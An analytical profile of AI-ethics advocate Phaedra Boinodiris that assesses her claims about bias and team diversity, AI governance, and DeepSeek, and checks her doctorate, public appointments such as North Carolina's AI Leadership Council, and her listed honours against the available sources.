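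They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it were not a fair sample of the population. Another received data without the flaw. The other two received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a short plain-language guide to correcting the flaw.

Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made algorithms more accurate but not less biased. The guide reduced bias in the algorithms of engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it and produced worse algorithms than those who had only the reminder.

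The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, or that engineers who showed less unconscious bias about gender and careers on a psychological test did. This is the point that matters most to Boinodiris, and it counts against the frat-house line, at least as a claim about individual programmers.

But two men's algorithms were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions across the sexes made them more accurate. This is an example of the diversity theorem, and it supports her claim that varied teams build more accurate models, but it doesn't show that they build fairer ones.

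The experiment has limits as a test of her view. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, too few to say much about them. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, whereas members of a real team can influence each other's decisions for better or worse. The engineers also couldn't choose the data or ask whether the algorithm was a good idea.

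Boinodiris cares most about those choices, and she objects to a "tiny homogeneous group" deciding which datasets train the models that everyone uses. If data is the main source of bias, she is right to worry about who picks it. Cowgill and colleagues did not test whether a more varied group would pick better data. A nurse would probably notice patients missing from a dataset sooner than a programmer, but that is an argument for subject expertise, which is easier to defend than a general rule that "the wider the variety, the better". A company with biased hiring data and a limited budget should fix the data first.

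The 2025 review offers weaker evidence. In it, Rudden and Boinodiris say that Bast AI raised the return on investment at Maryville University by working with educators as well as coders. They give no figure for the increase, and Bast AI is Rudden's company.

### The DeepSeek claim

Rudden and Boinodiris also wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, had confirmed their view that meaningful AI does not need massive datasets and supercomputers. They were wrong about the data. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, the training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of about 2,000 specialised chips, and people were impressed by how little computing it had used for a model of that quality.

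Their broader idea may still be right, though DeepSeek's general-purpose models are the wrong evidence for it. They favour using ontologies, which are structured maps of the concepts in a field and how they relate, to keep a chatbot accurate and its answers traceable. A university's help desk could well do better with a modest model and a carefully checked map of its own courses than with a larger model alone.

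### Selling the remedy

Boinodiris recommends AI governance, which her employer, IBM, sells. IBM is open about this, and Goyal and colleagues present it as an advantage, describing IBM as one of the few companies that both provide AI and have a consulting practice for using it responsibly. The training introduces clients to watsonx.governance, much as CityOne introduced players to IBM's products.

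She tells people who think governance slows innovation that poor governance wastes money. In the *Agentic AI* interview she said that 75% of investments in AI fail, often because people don't trust the system or trust it too much. She attributed the figure to "many analysts" without naming a study. Goyal and colleagues say that 80% of efforts are stuck at the proof-of-concept stage, and they blame poor fit with business strategy as well as mistrust. Neither figure shows that governance would have saved the projects. Showing that would require comparing similar projects with and without governance.

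The mechanism is still plausible. Training staff to judge a tool's output should make them less likely to work around it because they distrust it, or to pass on its mistakes because they trust it blindly.

Her commercial interest is a reason to check her claims, but some of her advice would be inconvenient for IBM. Independent auditors would compete with its consultants, and customers who followed her advice on contracts would demand spot checks on IBM's AI too. If IBM routinely agreed to those checks, that would be stronger support for her case than the 75% figure.

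## What is on record about her doctoral study, public appointments and honours?

### The doctorate

For some years Boinodiris's biographies have described her as working towards a PhD in AI and ethics. UNC Kenan-Flagler and an older IBM biography place her at SMARTlab, a research institute at University College Dublin. A third biography, from the Kenan Institute, does not mention Dublin but is the only one to credit "a generous scholarship from the European Union in collaboration with NYU" (New York University). All three probably refer to the same doctorate, though none names the European funding programme or explains what NYU contributed.

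Lizbeth Goodman founded SMARTlab in Britain in 1992 and moved it to Dublin in 2010, according to UCD. It is now based mainly with the Inclusive Design Research Centre at the university's College of Engineering and Architecture. UCD's *SMARTlab* describes its purpose as creative technology for social change. Its doctorate is officially called the Thematic PhD in Inclusive Design and Creative Technology Innovation, and UCD previously called it the SMARTlab Practice-based PhD, so "AI and ethics" is probably Boinodiris's subject, not the title of her degree.

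In a practice-based PhD, the candidate makes something as part of the research, such as an artwork, a tool or a course, and explains what it adds to knowledge. For example, UCD's list of current candidates includes Vincent Hyland, an artist who is developing a multimedia kit for learning about the sea outdoors. His published natural history of the Skellig coast counts as a major contribution to his doctorate. Another candidate on the list, Matt Glowatz, lectures in UCD's business college and studies teaching with augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. He set out to measure students' motivation and engagement, and also what they learned and retained, which most studies of INNOV8 did not do.

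The programme suits people with jobs. UCD's *SMARTlab Research* describes a mix of academic and industry-led work, with candidates including managers at Microsoft and Dell. UCD's *PhD Programme Alumni* counts 62 graduates, some of them from other universities. Boinodiris, an IBM executive who had spent years making serious games, would fit in well. But no thesis title, supervisor or publication from her doctorate seems to be public, so it is impossible to say what she has made or tested for it.

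Her name was not on UCD's list of candidates in September 2025. This is only weak evidence that she had left or finished, because the list was unreliable. It also omitted Ross Smith, a Microsoft manager who is a SMARTlab PhD scholar, according to KMWorld's *Connect with Ross Smith*. The list still included Glowatz, although it gave his period of study as 2018 to 2024.

According to the biography published with Rudden and Boinodiris's article in March 2025, she was "currently pursuing" the PhD. Her member profile at Cognitive World, the think tank that published the article, still contained the same phrase in November 2026, but the profile is undated and may be old. IBM's biography of her listed no doctorate in July 2026. That text is only a few lines long and also omits an award from IBM itself, so the writer may have been saving space.

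The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (NCDIT), which supports a state council on which she sits, provides better evidence. In June 2026, its *AI Leadership Council Members* showed "Ph.D." after six people's names but not after Boinodiris's. She had probably not completed the doctorate by then, unless the department had failed to update her entry. Whether she was still working on it is unknown. Glowatz's dates suggest that a long period of study would not be unusual for somebody with a full-time job.

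### Future World Alliance

Smith and Boinodiris are co-founders of Future World Alliance, a tax-exempt American charity (a 501(c)(3)) for AI ethics education from kindergarten through high school. IBM's older biography describes the Alliance's work as "curating" this education, which suggests choosing and presenting other people's material more than writing a curriculum. The Alliance's known output fits that description, since it consists of online talks by guest speakers, mostly for teachers.

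One of these, Future World Alliance's *What we learned from our AI-Empowered Hackathon*, was about using a short competition to introduce students to generative AI. The speakers were James Barrood, who sits on the Alliance's board, and Roopak Gupta, a technology entrepreneur. They promised to explain how they assessed what students learned, how they kept the students' work original, and what they would change next time. Judging by its description, this session seems the most useful, because a teacher could copy the format and avoid the mistakes. However, the hackathon has no published results, and it is unclear whether the Alliance or the speakers organised it.

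Future World Alliance's *Teaching the AI-Native Generation* featured Joya Scarlata, a marketing director who devised an "AI Literacy Pyramid". Learners start with awareness of AI and progress to using it to solve problems and reason about strategy. In the alliance's *Machines Move Fast. Humanity Matters More*, Holly Kelly, a school improvement director in Illinois, argued that children need social and emotional skills, such as pausing before they react, to use AI responsibly.

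The fourth session, Future World Alliance's *The future of education isn’t artificial intelligence, it’s authentic intelligence*, was further from the charity's stated purpose. It advertised AI as a "personal wellness coach" that could take on administrative tasks for overworked teachers. Saving teachers' time is a good aim, but a teacher who pastes a pupil's reports into a chatbot may be giving a company private information about a child. A charity for AI ethics ought to cover that risk, but the advertised programme did not.

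Boinodiris was not listed as a speaker at any of the four sessions. The public record contains no attendance figures, curriculum for schools or count of the children who have benefited. The Alliance holds events, but its effect on schools is unknown.

### North Carolina's AI Leadership Council

Her seat on North Carolina's AI Leadership Council is the best documented of her public roles because the state published it. Governor Josh Stein created the council through Executive Order 24 on 2 September 2025. Its task is to advise the governor and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training, according to NCDIT's *Governor Stein Announces Executive Order on AI* (2025).

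The order also set up an AI Accelerator inside NCDIT as the state's centre for AI governance, research and training, and required every state agency to have an AI Oversight Team. It also outlined a programme to teach the public about AI and how to avoid fraud. The oversight teams are closest to Boinodiris's own advice on accountability, though NCDIT's announcement did not specify whether they would have the budget and the veto she recommends.

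NCDIT's *North Carolina Launches AI Leadership Council to Drive Innovation* (2025) named 28 members, including Boinodiris. The state's secretaries of information technology and commerce chaired the council. The other members included four state legislators, university researchers, a county commissioner, executives from Bank of America and the software company SAS, and Hannah Drummond, a registered nurse and vice-president of the state's trade union federation. Rudden and Boinodiris had called for nurses, teachers and firefighters to help shape AI, and the council at least included people who were not programmers.

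The council first met on 4 November 2025 at North Carolina State University in Raleigh. According to NCDIT's *AI Leadership Council*, it met again in January, April and June 2026. Its four subcommittees covered workforce, governance and safety, innovation in government, and technology and data. Each met online twice, for 90 minutes each time. Three hours is very little time to write a state's policy on AI safety, so members or NCDIT's staff must have done much of the work between meetings.

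On 1 July 2026 the council released its Strategic Roadmap. NCDIT's *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026) described 17 goals under three priorities:

- protecting residents from harm by AI, with safeguards for workers, consumers and important public systems;
- preparing people for present and future jobs, and keeping the state attractive to business;
- improving what government does for residents.

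The goals include trustworthy AI, wider AI literacy, privacy, accountability and protection from scams. Much of this matches what Boinodiris has argued for years, but these sources do not show how much she influenced the goals. The governor had already made literacy and governance aims of the executive order, two months before the council met. NCDIT credits the roadmap to the council as a whole. It publishes minutes for the full council but no materials for the subcommittees, and its public member list does not show which subcommittee she joined.

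The council is advisory, so its goals will matter only if the governor, the agencies or the legislature act on them. Some members work for companies, including IBM and SAS, that could sell the state what the council recommends, which is hard to avoid if a state wants advice from people who build AI. There is no evidence that any member steered the roadmap towards a product, but publishing the subcommittees' membership and minutes would make that easier to judge.

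### Other boards

The sources for her remaining appointments are biographies. The Kenan Institute lists her on the editorial board of the *Journal of Future Robotic Life* and the board of the Marbles Museum. It also calls her "PEP exec for the State of WA" without explaining the abbreviation. The 2025 biography mentions the advisory boards of "several academic institutions" but doesn't name them. She has also served on the leadership team of IBM's Academy of Technology, where she worked on starting new internal ventures.

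### Honours

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it recognises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Top 100 Women in the Games Industry | Women in Games International | Women working in games | Biographies only |
| 2011 | Fellow | American Democracy Institute | Not stated | Biographies only |
| 2013 | Outstanding Young Alumni Award | UNC Kenan-Flagler | Career leadership and commitment to the school | The school's own announcement |
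| 2018 | Social Innovator Award | IBM, her employer | Not stated | Biographies only |
| 2019 | "United Nations Woman of Influence in STEM and Inclusivity" | Unidentified | Influence in science and technology, and inclusion, judging by the title | Biographies only |
| By March 2025 | Fellow | Royal Society of Arts (RSA) | Membership of the society | Biographies only |
| By 2025 | Responsible AI Leader of the Year | AI 2030 | Leadership in responsible AI | Biographies only |
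| 2026 | Women in AI Honoree | Unidentified | Not stated | One speaker biography |

The Kenan Institute, Cognitive World and the 2025 article list her honours in almost identical wording. They are the same list published in three places, so their agreement is not additional evidence for the honours.

All three wrongly date the alumni award to 2014. She received it at a ceremony on 1 November 2013, according to the school's announcement, which Plexus Capital reprinted on 14 November 2013. She was one of eight winners that evening. The error is trivial, but nobody seems to have checked the date as the list spread from site to site.

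The games honour has a similar problem. IBM's older biography puts it in the same sentence as the 2019 award, so both appear to date from 2019. But the biography with her 2008 blog post already mentioned an honour from Women in Games International, so 2007 is much more likely.

The name of the 2019 award suggests that the United Nations gave it, but none of her biographies mentions a UN agency, a ceremony or a judging panel, and no awarding body has been identified. One of the many outside organisations that work with the UN may have given it at an event or through a partnership, which would make it a different honour from an award by the UN itself. Until the awarding body is known, the award is best described as one that her biographies attribute to the UN.

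Boinodiris is a Fellow of the RSA, a London charity that promotes social improvement and is separate from the Royal Society, which elects leading scientists. People usually become RSA Fellows by applying or accepting a nomination, and they pay an annual subscription. The letters FRSA after her name therefore indicate membership, not a prize for a particular achievement. According to VentureBeat, she already used them when she was an executive consultant on IBM's "Trust in AI" team.

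The speaker page for the 2025 event in Jaén calls her "AI 2030 Responsible AI Leader of the Year". IBM's current biography omits the first "AI", which makes 2030 look like the year of the prize. AI 2030 is an organisation that wants to make responsible AI standard practice. It honours several people, including a business professor at Pepperdine, as Pepperdine Graziadio Business School's *Cole Short Recognized With the AI 2030 Award* reports.

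KMWorld calls Boinodiris a "2026 Women in AI Honoree" but does not say who gave the honour. IBM's phrase "Top 100 Women Shaping AI Today" could refer to the same one. At least two lists of 100 women in AI appeared in 2026, and they measured different things. Two investors at the venture capital firm Flybridge reviewed nearly 1,000 nominations, some of them self-nominations, for its *Announcing the 2026 100 Women in AI* (2026). AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) gave weight to an executive's seniority and the size of her organisation's AI business, which would favour someone at IBM. Boinodiris's honour may come from one of these lists or from another.

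IBM and KMWorld also describe *AI for the Rest of Us* as "nominated #1 book to read in 2024" by Constellation Research, a technology research firm. It is unclear from this wording whether the book was ranked first or only nominated.

The Kenan Institute and Cognitive World both credit her with five patents, but neither gives a title, number or date for any of them. Patent offices publish inventors' names, so the claim should be fairly easy to check. She may not own the patents herself. Companies usually own the patents on what their employees invent at work, so if these came from her years at IBM, she is probably listed as an inventor and IBM as the owner.
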